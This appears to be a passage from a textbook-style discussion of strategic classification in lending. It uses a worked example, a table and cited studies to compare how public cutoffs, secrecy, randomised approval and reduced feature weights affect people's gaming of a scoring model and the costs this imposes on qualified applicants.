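*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) shows that guarding a classifier against gaming tends to increase the social burden, which is the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted.

Suppose 400 applicants have scores spread evenly between 8 and 12, and those at 10 or above would repay. As in the earlier example, acceptance is worth 2, each extra point costs 1, and a higher reported score does not make anyone more able to repay.

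| Rule | Unqualified accepted | Qualified rejected | Total cost to qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cutoff of 10 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Public cutoff of 12 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Public cutoff of 11, each point costs 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Secret cutoff of 10, nobody moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret cutoff of 12, nobody moves | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Public rule, chance of approval rises steadily from 0 at 8 to 1 at 12 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

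With a public cutoff of 12, the lender makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants between 10 and 12 also have to game the model. If document checks double the cost of each point, people move at most one point, so the lender can lower the cutoff to 11. This halves the burden, not counting the cost of the checks. Doubling the cost also helps a conformal guarantee. When the reward rises steadily with the score, it halves u, and a fall in u from 1 to 0.5 raises coverage from 74% to 86%.

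In Colombia, manipulation was lower in municipalities with more community organisations and newspaper readers to watch politicians. Camacho and Conover call this evidence suggestive, since these municipalities may have differed in other ways.

### Secrecy

Hiding the rule worked fairly well in Kenya. When participants did not see the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behavior went against the direction it rewarded. When participants did see it, 75% went in the rewarded direction, though most of these individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

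But secrecy can also lower accuracy. In the table, a secret cutoff of 12 rejects 200 qualified people because the lender set it expecting applicants to respond, and they don't know they need to. Ghalme and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error from hiding a classifier the "price of opacity". The lender could avoid this error by setting the secret cutoff at 10, but would then accept all 200 unqualified applicants if the rule leaked.

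Secrecy therefore helps a conformal or test-based guarantee only while the secrecy lasts, and the lender may not notice when it ends. Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning how to improve or whether the lender made a mistake. Björkegren and colleagues point out that EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

### Random decisions

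The last rule in the table removes the reason to game the model without hiding anything. Each extra point raises the chance of approval by 25 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to an applicant, but gaining the point costs 1. Applicants therefore don't change their features, which still resemble those in the calibration file. They also no longer cluster at a cutoff, and that clustering had made it impossible to find a finite L in total variation distance.

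The lender must randomize decisions over a wide enough range of scores. If the chance of approval rose from 0 to 1 over a single point, that point would be worth 2 and people would again find it worthwhile to raise their score. Randomizing also means that the lender rejects 50 qualified applicants by chance and treats people with identical scores differently. If rejected applicants can try again, they will eventually be approved by chance, so the lender has to keep its first decision for each person. The calculation assumes that applicants care only about their average gain, but someone desperate for a loan may still find a slightly better chance worthwhile.

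### Causal features and smaller weights

Using features that cause the outcome can make the response less harmful, though it may not make it weaker. If applicants raise the prediction by 1 and their true capacity by 0.5, the net shift is only 0.5, so coverage is again 86% instead of 74%. Applicants still have to pay down debt, for example, but doing so also makes them financially stronger. The lender has to know which features have this effect, and learning that is as hard as the causal problem Miller and colleagues describe.

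A simpler policy is to remove every feature that people can easily change. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this sometimes made predictions worse, because easily changed features also contained useful information. Their adjusted rule keeps some of these features but gives them less weight. When predicting income, it cut the weight on outgoing texts by about three-quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

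A small calculation shows why less weight can help. Suppose a feature with variance 1 predicts capacity perfectly before release. Afterwards, people raise it by g times its weight θ, where g varies from person to person with mean 1 and variance 1, independently of the original feature. The lender can subtract the average effect from every prediction, but cannot correct for differences between people. The mean squared error is therefore

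(1 − θ)² + θ⁴.

The first term is the information lost by using too little of the feature, and the second is the noise from uneven gaming. The error is 1 at full weight (θ = 1) and reaches its minimum of about 0.29 at θ ≈ 0.59.

Smaller weights also help people who do not game the model. Because the lender subtracts the average effect from everyone, its prediction for an honest person is on average θ² lower than it would be if nobody responded. This gap falls from 1 at full weight to 0.35 at the best weight. In Kenya, the adjusted rule's error was 2% larger than the standard rule's when nobody had a reason to manipulate, and 11% smaller when participants saw the formula.

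A lender can also give the whole model less influence over decisions. If a passing score leads to approval only half the time because a human reviewer decides the other half independently, passing is worth 1 instead of 2, and applicants move at most one point. A worst-case threshold then has fewer responses to cover. But reviewers can also respond to incentives, as the Colombian officials did.
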